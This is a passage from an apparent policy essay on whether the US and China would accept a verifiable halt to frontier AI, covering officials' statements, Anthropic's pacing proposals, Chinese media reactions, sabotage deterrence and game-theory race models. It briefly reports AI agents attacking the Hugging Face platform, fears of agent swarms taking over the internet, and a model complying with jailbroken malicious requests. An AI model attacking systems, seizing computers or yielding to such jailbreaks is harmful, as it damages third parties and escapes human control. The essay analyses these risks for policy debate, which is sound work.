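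Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on AI talks with China, has been just as firm about the lead. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026), a Reuters article, reports that in May he called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said it was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all. In September he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" and there would be "no day after tomorrow" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

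This statement is about how terrible losing would be, and in the footrace calculation, a country that dreads losing has more reason to cancel. If the loser forfeits 900 points instead of 300, a country needs a 90% chance of winning before it should run. Bessent would probably reply that nobody has offered him a cancellation he can trust. In that case his conclusion makes sense, because Goldstein and Salib also tell their runners to run if they can't cancel. The disagreement is then less about how much to fear China than about whether anyone could check that China had stopped.

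Bessent has since softened his tone. By early October he was criticising AI "alarmism" while conceding that more cooperation with China was desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026). In November he described a dialogue in which the two governments exchange methods for testing advanced models and tell each other about serious incidents, but which includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump himself rejects a slowdown because he sees AI leadership as central to the competition with China, and he and his allies dismiss AI company leaders' safety warnings as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

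Officials said much of this shortly before or after summits with Xi, when they had good reason to sound unwilling. Their remarks are better evidence of what the administration wants others to believe about its position than of what it would sign. But nobody in the administration has publicly named terms on which it would accept a halt.

### The case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the paper behind the company's May post on American leadership, makes the most developed argument for keeping ahead. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the US government has tightened export controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, so China gets nothing comparable to a model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the controls have stayed loose and Chinese companies are nearly level. Anthropic thinks the United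 States could lock in the 12-to-24-month lead if it acts soon.

Anthropic expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. It fears that an authoritarian government with the best AI could automate surveillance and repression, which have always needed large numbers of human enforcers, and could put new military capabilities into use within weeks. This argument does not depend on a decisive strategic advantage, so it holds even if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that the winner could not dominate the losers. But it is also a weaker reason to refuse a halt. If nobody can win outright, a verified halt would not deprive the United States of a victory. It would freeze the contest while the United States is ahead, which is close to what Anthropic wants, provided that the freeze holds.

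*2028* also argues that a lead is good for safety, because if Chinese companies are level or just behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models without enough testing and the US government will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic adds that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year, and CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

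These numbers are a fair reason to worry about who reaches the frontier first, although they mostly concern people misusing AI. A model that refuses bad requests could still be hard to control. The claim that a lead would reduce the pressure is more doubtful, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be competing with one another even with a two-year lead over China. Anthropic also stands to gain commercially from restrictions on Chinese companies, which are its competitors.

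Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they will go best when the United States is far ahead, because a large lead brings influence. But a United States that was two years ahead, though it could get better terms for a halt, would have less reason to want one. In *2028*, Anthropic mostly proposes using the lead to set rules and norms and to encourage safety elsewhere, which falls far short of a halt.

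### Spending the lead

By September Amodei wanted to use part of the lead to slow down. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* were the acceleration in AI research and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

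He also said he had not supported a pause when people first proposed one in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from the extra time. Now the models are strong enough to study, and he thinks an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposes a slowdown that he calls "pacing", which he says "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The proposal has three parts. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, a step Anthropic committed to taking immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian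 ones as far as possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei cites Bessent in the essay and agrees with him that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He writes that Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and that if the projects succeeded anyway, China could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard summarises the passage as saying that democracies can therefore slow down only by the amount of their lead. Amodei also asked the US government to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, out of Chinese hands. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he wanted the government to do more against smugglers and against Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

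A lead of four to eight months is too short for a slowdown of one or two years. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for in May would be long enough, which explains why Amodei asks for a slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay. The controls are supposed to create the time that the slowdown would use. But if American companies slow down until Chinese companies are level, they will end up in the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic's paper warned about, with stronger AI on both sides. Amodei's plan avoids this if the controls widen the lead at least as fast as the slowdown uses it up, or if China agrees to slow down too.

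*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, notes that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but does not ask for a slowdown.

### A gift to China?

Leavy replied to Amodei in the online magazine UnHerd four days after the essay appeared. In his view there are two ways to win the AI race, and Amodei's plan would spoil both. One is to reach superintelligence first, which a slowdown would delay. The other is to publish the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Amodei wants inspectors in the laboratories, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Leavy thinks China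 already leads in open models. He reports that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months and that developing countries are coming to depend on Chinese AI.

The point about open models is the stronger of the two, because even a short slowdown would hurt American developers in a way that a lead in closed models does not offset. The point about superintelligence is weaker as a reply to Amodei, who would slow down only as far as the lead allows. It would be a strong reply to someone who wanted the United States to stop on its own for years. It does not apply to a halt that binds both countries, unless China cheats.

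How much of its lead a state gives up in a slowdown also depends on the size of the slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from the estimate that the United States has ten times as much compute as China. If safety rules used up 2% of American compute, the ratio would fall only from 10 to 9.8. This is a good defence of testing requirements and outside evaluators, but it doesn't apply to a halt, which would stop all the frontier training that the compute is for.

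In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed legislation requiring risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, along with a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He repeated that the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for AI incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer to people who say that China makes caution impossible, which is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills on chip controls, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic for racing, agrees with him on this.

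The November essay is less encouraging about a halt. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In terms of the footrace, he thinks careful developers can make the risk of losing control very small. Someone who shares that belief and expects the United States to stay ahead has little reason to agree to a halt.

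A few weeks later, Amodei was slightly more open to a halt. On 7 December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and that he warned against the United States delaying alone. This is hard to reconcile with "undesirable", though it fits "infeasible", since he may doubt that anyone can meet the condition. His position is also closer to that of Scher and colleagues at MIRI than it was in the November essay, because they too want a halt that covers China and that inspectors can check. Amodei and the MIRI group still disagree about how dangerous it would be to continue without one.

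## Would the trailing state see a halt as a trap or a relief?

A global freeze of the kind Amodei says he would support needs China's consent. Beijing could see it as a trap that holds China in second place, or as relief from a race it expects to lose. Chinese officials and commentators mostly talk about it as a trap.

### The reaction to Amodei

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, 12 days before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi. The next day, an editorial in the Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). On 14 September the Commerce Ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony ...", as Stan reported, although it was one executive's opinion, not American policy.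 The same day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026).

The Global Times made the argument at more length on 16 September in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst interviewed for the article, thought that the executives calling for a slowdown and the officials ruling out a moratorium wanted the same thing. He said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will "want everyone else to slow down", and he expected no company to slow itself down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Two days later, the newspaper's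 *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) added that these companies were still buying computing power, building new models and preparing to go public.

Ma's argument depends on the American lead being small and shrinking. Qi supported it with Stanford's 2.7% figure, which reflects only the preferences of ordinary users. The American lead in compute is much larger, and a company relying on that lead would have less need for a slowdown to stay ahead.

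Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, was more generous to Amodei but reached a similar conclusion. In *Amodei wants to turn a frontier slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI* (2026, in Chinese), he accepted that Amodei may really want to reduce the danger, but thought Amodei also meant the slowdown to hold China back. Hu had direct evidence for the second motive, because Amodei openly calls for tighter chip controls in his essay. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator whom Stan quotes, saw a contradiction in seeking China's cooperation on the pace of AI development while trying to widen the lead over China.

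These complaints are about a slowdown combined with chip controls. Li Yuhua's essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *Behind America's AI slowdown debate, another "Hongmen banquet" for China* (2026, in Chinese), also applies to a deal that binds both countries. The title refers to a feast in ancient China at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. If China refuses to join a slowdown, Li expects Americans to accuse it of shirking its responsibility for safety. If China accepts, the agreement will need model tests, monitoring of compute and outside verification. American companies already have standards for much of this, which could become the international template and limit China's room to catch up.

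Chinese readers had some reason to distrust restrictions justified by safety. In June the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, which temporarily barred all foreigners from using them. Hu Dingkun wrote in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily that the United States was using safety as a pretext to create a technology gap and keep the best tools for itself (*Who is the "supervillain" of global AI?*, 2026, in Chinese).

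### How much weight state media can bear

The People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, publishes the Global Times. An article in the Global Times shows what the authorities are content for people to read, but it is much weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders think in private or would sign. All of this appeared shortly before a summit, when Beijing had as much reason as the Americans to sound unwilling.

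The Global Times also took varying positions. On 14 September it quoted Chinese experts as saying that declaring a winner would not make the shared risks disappear, and that cooperation was the only way forward (Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* cautions that individual experts' public views are not straightforward to interpret, given the political realities of the Chinese system.

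The Foreign Ministry's statements are the best evidence of the official position, and they softened within a day. When a Bloomberg reporter asked Guo to say more on 15 September, he replied that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against losing control of it. He also said that a few countries or companies could hardly find a solution alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel (Guancha's *China responds again on AI risk* (2026, in Chinese)). Neither of his answers accepted or rejected a slowdown.

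Beijing was also answering a private proposal that came with tighter chip controls. Washington has not offered China a halt that would bind both countries equally, so nobody has seen how Beijing would respond to one. Hostility to the subject of AI safety would probably not be the obstacle. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that Western writing on AI safety does surprisingly well in Chinese technology media. In January an influential account on the messaging app WeChat published a faithful and earnest summary of an earlier Amodei essay on the dangers of AI.

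### Geneva

Chinese officials' conduct in negotiations is better evidence than newspaper articles. In May 2024 the two governments met in Geneva for their first official talks on AI safety. McGuire, who served in the Biden administration, says that the United States sent leading technical experts, who described the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats, who complained about American export controls on chips. The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted the controls.

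McGuire concludes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. His account comes from one side of the talks, and the Economist's unnamed sources may too. The same behaviour could come from a government that takes the risks seriously and wants chips in return for its cooperation. Lizzi Lee of the US-based Asia Society told Castillo and Chan what she thinks Beijing would ask: if Washington wants cooperation on frontier safety while restricting China's access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

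Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that safety work done as a half-hearted concession will fail, and that the United States should walk away if looser chip controls are all that China wants.

Later in 2024, the two countries agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. McGuire calls this a sensible step but a poor template for harder agreements, which would probably constrain China's development of AI. Although two episodes are limited evidence, this agreement and the Geneva talks suggest that China will sign promises that don't set it back in the AI race, and will ask for chips before it signs anything else.

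### Arms control as a tool of the stronger side

Chinese strategists have a general reason to distrust any limit proposed by a stronger rival. According to McGuire, leading strategists in China's army regard arms control as a "struggle" in which the strongest countries try to stay ahead, and they think the Soviet Union's concessions to the United States in arms talks contributed to its decline. Beijing has also long refused substantive limits on its nuclear weapons.

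Tong Zhao, a Carnegie expert on nuclear arms control, told the Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. The article links this scepticism to the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century, in which stronger powers forced a weak China to open its ports and give up territory. That history has made officials wary of deals that might lock China into second-tier status. Some also suspect that requests to share safety data are a ruse to obtain Chinese technology.

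An arms limit protects the stronger side if the weaker one would otherwise have caught up, but a limit that binds both can protect the weaker side if the stronger one was about to pull away. The strategists' rule therefore depends on a prediction about who would have gained ground without the treaty. The Soviet lesson is about a state that bargained away an advantage, and a China that is falling behind in AI would have less to bargain away.

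### When a tie is worth having

Goldstein and Salib's footrace can also show when a trailing country should want a halt. With the earlier payoffs (100 points for winning, −300 for losing and 0 for a halt), a country with a 5% chance of winning can expect −280 points from racing, so it would see a halt as a relief.

But that calculation assumes that a halt does the trailing country no harm. If the Chinese strategists are right, being held in second place under foreign inspection is a harm, *h*. The trailing country then prefers a halt only if 400*p* − 300 is less than −*h*, where *p* is its chance of winning. The numbers below are invented, like the earlier ones.

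| Trailing country's chance of winning | Value of racing | Halt that costs it nothing | Halt that costs it 100 | Halt that costs it 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −280 | accept | accept | accept |
| 20% | −220 | accept | accept | accept |
| 40% | −140 | accept | accept | refuse |
| 60% | −60 | accept | refuse | refuse |
| 80% | +20 | refuse | refuse | refuse |

A trailing government should sign even a humiliating treaty if it puts its chances of winning the race at 20%, but hold out for better terms if it puts them at 40%. Two Chinese officials could easily differ by that much, because Chinese companies are only months behind American ones on models but have perhaps a tenth of their compute.

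Most of the people who say Beijing should welcome a tie are American, including Goldstein and Salib and the blog Astral Codex Ten. A Chinese official could hardly say in public that China should stop the race because it is losing, so the lack of such statements is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think.

Some prominent Chinese experts do favour going slower, for a different reason. At an event in the US Capitol in April 2026, Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for global efforts to regulate and even slow AI development. Xue argued that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". The Economist also reports that Chinese diplomats have floated the idea of "pausing" AI development. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suspects that China's stated worries are a performance meant "to make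 the Americans look bad". Fudan University has published an account of a pause that would require laboratories in several countries to stop together, under verification, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind.

Other advisers do not want this. On 2 December, at a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao wants rules that make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. Gao and Xue both advise the Chinese government, but there is no public evidence of which one its leaders listen to on this question.

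### A treaty that mostly checks America

An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), includes a scenario in which the trailing state demands the deal. It is one of three short stories about the future at the end of the report, which Scher and Thiergart call plausible but do not present as their main predictions. In the story, an American company working with the US government builds an AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips, and no other state has stolen the system. China fears that the Americans will use it to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI until it is far above human level, so it threatens war if development continues.

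The two governments sign what Scher and Thiergart call a "mostly one-directional agreement" to avoid a war that could become nuclear. China can verify that American development is moving slowly. Monitoring falls mostly on the United States because China has so few chips. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

The 80% figure is close to the current US share of the world's frontier computing power. The Economist puts the combined US and Chinese share at 90%, so if the United States has seven to ten times as much as China, its own share is roughly 80%. Counting and inspecting chips would then burden mainly Americans, since most of the data centres under inspection would be in the United States. This partly answers Li Yuhua, though the model tests could still follow American standards.

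The story depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that China knows how far the Americans have got, although American companies have kept their best models inside the company for months. The second is that Washington believes China's threat of war. Without that threat, the United States would have little reason to sign. Scher and Thiergart note elsewhere in the same report that if the United States keeps its lead through strong chip controls and tight security, it may not need an international agreement in the short term, because it could control frontier development by regulating its own companies. So the large gap that makes China want the deal also lets the United States do without it.

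### Sabotage as the alternative

A trailing state that can threaten to sabotage its rival's AI project may not need a treaty. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describe this kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this doctrine, each state refrains from an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

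A rival would start by spying on the project. It could then use hackers or insiders to quietly spoil training runs, escalate to open cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling, and, at the extreme, fire missiles at the data centres. Frontier data centres are large and cannot move, so they are easier to attack than to protect. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the superpowers are already in roughly this position, whether or not they have declared it.

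The footrace numbers show why a leader might take the threat seriously. Suppose sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping the race for both countries, which returns them to 0, and each loses 50 points in the fighting.

- The trailing country, with a 5% chance of winning, expects −280 if it only races. If it also attacks, it expects half of −280, minus 50, which is −190, so attacking makes sense.
- The leading country, with a 95% chance, expected +80 from racing. If it expects an attack, this falls to half of 80, minus 50, which is −10. It now prefers a halt worth 0.

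The threat of sabotage works best for a state that is nearly certain to lose the race. Two countries with even odds each expect −100 from racing and −100 from attacking, so neither gains by carrying out the threat. A trailing state that believed it was about to catch up would gain little from sabotage.

Sabotage also makes the trailing state less willing to accept a halt. It improves the state's fallback from −280 to −190, so the state should now refuse a halt worth −200 to it, which it would have accepted before. Sabotage doesn't require China to accept inspectors or foreign standards, or to sign an agreement that fixes it in second place.

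The arrangement would be much more dangerous than it looks from these numbers. If the losses from fighting exceeded 140 points, even a near-certain loser should not attack, and the losses from a war between nuclear powers could be far larger. An attack may also become less likely to succeed as the gap widens, because hacking is one of the abilities in which American models are furthest ahead. The leading state could spread its training over many sites or improve its AI through better methods, which missiles cannot destroy. Sabotage also stops only the projects that a rival notices and fears. Meanwhile, both countries would keep building stronger AI and running whatever risk of losing control comes with it.

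The leading state can make the same threat. Hu Xijin wrote that Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had discussed destroying Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching human-level AI first (*America tries to suffocate China and loses its own breath* (2026, in Chinese)). This is a hostile summary by a nationalist commentator, but if Chinese leaders share Hu's fear, they must consider that the United States might attack just as China was about to catch up. That lowers their chance of winning the race and should make a treaty that protects both sides more attractive.

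### What Beijing would have to believe

Chinese leaders' view of a halt probably depends most on whether they think China can catch up. McGuire thinks they believe China can overcome the eight-month American lead, and that while they believe this, they are extremely unlikely to accept real limits on closing it. He therefore wants the United States to widen the gap until they change their minds. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) also argues that a country rarely agrees to slow down while it is closing a gap this fast. Hu Xijin's claim that Chinese models are level with American ones or three to six months behind fits this confidence. Chinese complaints about export controls fit it less well, since they amount to an admission that China is short of what it needs most.

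Chinese leaders would also have to believe that AI can decide the rivalry. According to the Economist, Chinese experts tend to see AI as a source of economic growth, more like nuclear power than a nuclear weapon. A forthcoming paper by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire treats the spread of AI through the economy as more important in China's strategy than being first at the frontier, according to an interview with Chen published by Harvard's Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia. Hu Xijin offers a cruder version, describing American AI as an enormous head on a feeble body, while Chinese AI grows arms and legs in factories, banks and hospitals.

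If losing the race is worth −60 points instead of −300, and winning is worth only 20, a country with a 5% chance of winning expects −56 from racing. A halt worth −100 is then worse than losing. Leaders who do not believe in superintelligence would get little relief from a halt, and might see the inspectors as a worse problem than losing the race. On the other hand, existing and narrower systems would stay in use, and those are most of what a country needs to put AI into its factories. If China's leaders doubt that superintelligence is coming, they could therefore give up little by accepting a halt, though it would also bring them little relief.

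These beliefs may be changing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Chinese AI companies have begun to expect human-level AI but do not yet take superintelligence seriously. In November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's opinion, not a change of policy.

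China's view of a halt would also depend on its terms. Beijing wants AI governance to run through the United Nations, and in July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Euronews. A halt negotiated there, with tests that Chinese scientists helped write, would be harder to describe as a trap than one drafted in Washington while the chip controls stayed in force.

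China's prospects of making its own chips could lead it to refuse a halt or to accept one. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers have strong incentives to build a fully self-reliant chip supply chain, though Epoch expects Huawei to stay behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Leaders who think the factories will succeed soon after that have good reason to refuse a halt now, since they expect their position to improve. They would also have good reason to accept a long halt that left chipmaking alone, because China could close the compute gap while the Americans were barred from using their compute for frontier training. The MIRI draft's ban on research into faster AI chips would be harder on China, because its chips are slower, and leaders confident in their factories would probably ask for an exemption until Chinese chips were as good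 as Nvidia's.

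## What do game-theory models predict as the gap widens?

In the footrace calculations, each country's chance of winning was a guess, and a country could only run or stop. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, lets researchers derive those chances from the gap and work out each side's best reply to the other. Their models give conflicting results on whether a wide gap makes restraint easier, partly because restraint can mean taking more care while racing, slowing down, or stopping. The models show what governments would do if they had certain aims and reasoned well. They are not evidence about Washington or Beijing, so the assumptions matter as much as the results.

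### Cutting corners when rivals are close

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

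Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower can win only by setting its own at least Δ lower, so the best it can expect from winning is *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the follower to lower its own safety level and overtake it. At full enmity (*e* = 1) and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. At a gap of 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20%.

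Knowing a rival's capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams at full enmity and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, the formulas give a 42% chance of disaster if the teams know each other's capabilities and 33% if each knows only its own. If neither knows even its own capability, the risk is zero, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would help. The risk is highest when teams know each other's capabilities because it then comes from close races, which are fairly common. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk comes from weak winners, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too.

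Armstrong and colleagues' model has no option to halt, but the value of a halt can be compared with the expected payoffs from racing. At full enmity, the leader's expected payoff equals the gap, Δ, and the follower's is 0. If both countries value a halt at 0.5, the follower always wants it, and the leader wants it only while the gap is under 0.5. Goldstein and Salib's far-ahead runner also refuses to cancel the race, but the leader in Armstrong's model refuses because its lead lets it win safely.

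In this model the higher score always wins, but research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes luck in its model of two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state's chance of winning is proportional to *e*^(*mk*), where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant, *k* is capability minus safety, and *m* is a parameter called decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 in *k* wins 55% of the time if *m* is 2 and 73% of the time if *m* is 10.

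Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, and cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Whether publishing everyone's capabilities helps depends on decisiveness (*m*). In the case they plot, with capabilities up to 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, publishing makes the race safer if *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous if it is above. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances more.

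A wide gap can calm a race only if both sides know about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of long-range missiles in the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States thought it was behind and built quickly, but by 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this example to fit their model, so it doesn't test the model. But the same mistake is possible with AI, since American companies keep their best models internal for months before anyone else can test them.

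Hostility can also reverse the effect of the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier model by Stafford and others, in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a laggard holds back a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable. A wide gap is therefore less reassuring between states that expect defeat to be ruinous, as Bessent describes losing to China.

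### Two equal countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, presents a simpler model. Two countries want to be first to AI that can replace people in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives up some safety. The country that arrives first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a one-half chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

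If both countries start at the baseline, one that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, both countries accelerate even though both would be better off if neither did, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If *c* is larger, neither country has a reason to break mutual restraint. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country whose rival has already accelerated loses *c* whatever it does. With invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 0.2 for *x*, the gain is 24, so restraint can hold only if *c* is more than 24.

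The two countries are identical, so the only gap in this model is the one between the prizes, *A* − *B*. The researchers list unequal payoffs as a possible extension, but they don't try the case where one country is ahead. In the example, accelerating alone turns even odds into four to one. To add a lead, suppose that accelerating alone multiplies any country's odds by four, and that everything else stays the same.

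| Leading state's chance at equal pace | Leading state's gain from accelerating alone | Trailing state's gain from accelerating alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 24 |
| 80% | 11 | 24 |
| 95% | 3 | 10 |

In this extension, each country keeps to the baseline if the other does, provided *c* is larger than its own gain from accelerating. The leading state becomes easier to restrain as the gap widens, because it already has most of the total chance of winning. The trailing state is no easier to restrain at 80%, but it is much easier at 95%, because accelerating still leaves it very unlikely to win. A very wide gap therefore helps an agreement.

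### Four worlds

The model most directly relevant to a halt is in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), in which Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues set out to show that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. The group is based mainly at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two of its seven members are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

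Each of two states either races or pauses. Four quantities describe their situation:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leading state's advantage in compute, research progress, GDP and so on, combined into one number. It is 0 when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, when losing the race costs nothing, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states. Roussel and colleagues measure it against the value of a safe win, which is 1, and allow it to be larger than that.
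- Technological uncertainty, σ, is the inverse of decisiveness. When it is low, a small lead nearly always wins.

A state that pauses has a safety level *s* of 1, so it never causes a catastrophe. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*.

To find when a state would pause if its rival also paused, let *P* be its chance of winning if both race or both pause, and *Q* its chance if it races while its rival pauses.

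1. If it pauses too, it expects *P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *W*), which is the same as (1 − *W*) + *PW*.
2. If it races, it expects *Q*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *Q*)(1 − *W*).
3. Pausing is at least as good when *PW* ≥ *Q*[*W* − (1 − *s*)(1 + *C*)]. Dividing by *Q* and rearranging gives (1 − *s*)(1 + *C*) ≥ *W*(1 − *P*/*Q*).
4. Racing improves a state's score by 1 − *s*. With the formula for winning that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, this makes 1 − *P*/*Q* equal to (1 − *P*)(1 − e^(−*B*)), where *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ.

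Since 1 − *P* is the rival's chance of winning, the state pauses when

*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (the rival's chance of winning) − 1.

In a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with uncertainty of 0.1, *B* is 1.5 and the condition becomes *C* ≥ 5.18 × (the rival's chance) − 1.

| Gap | Leading state's chance if both do the same | Leading state pauses if the trailing state does | Trailing state pauses if the leading state does |
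|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | *C* above 1.59 | *C* above 1.59 |
| 0.1 | 73% | *C* above 0.39 | *C* above 2.79 |
| 0.2 | 88% | at any cost | *C* above 3.56 |

When the winner takes everything, *C* is how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat, as a multiple of the difference between victory and defeat. At a gap of 0.2, the trailing state has to think that *C* is more than 3.5.

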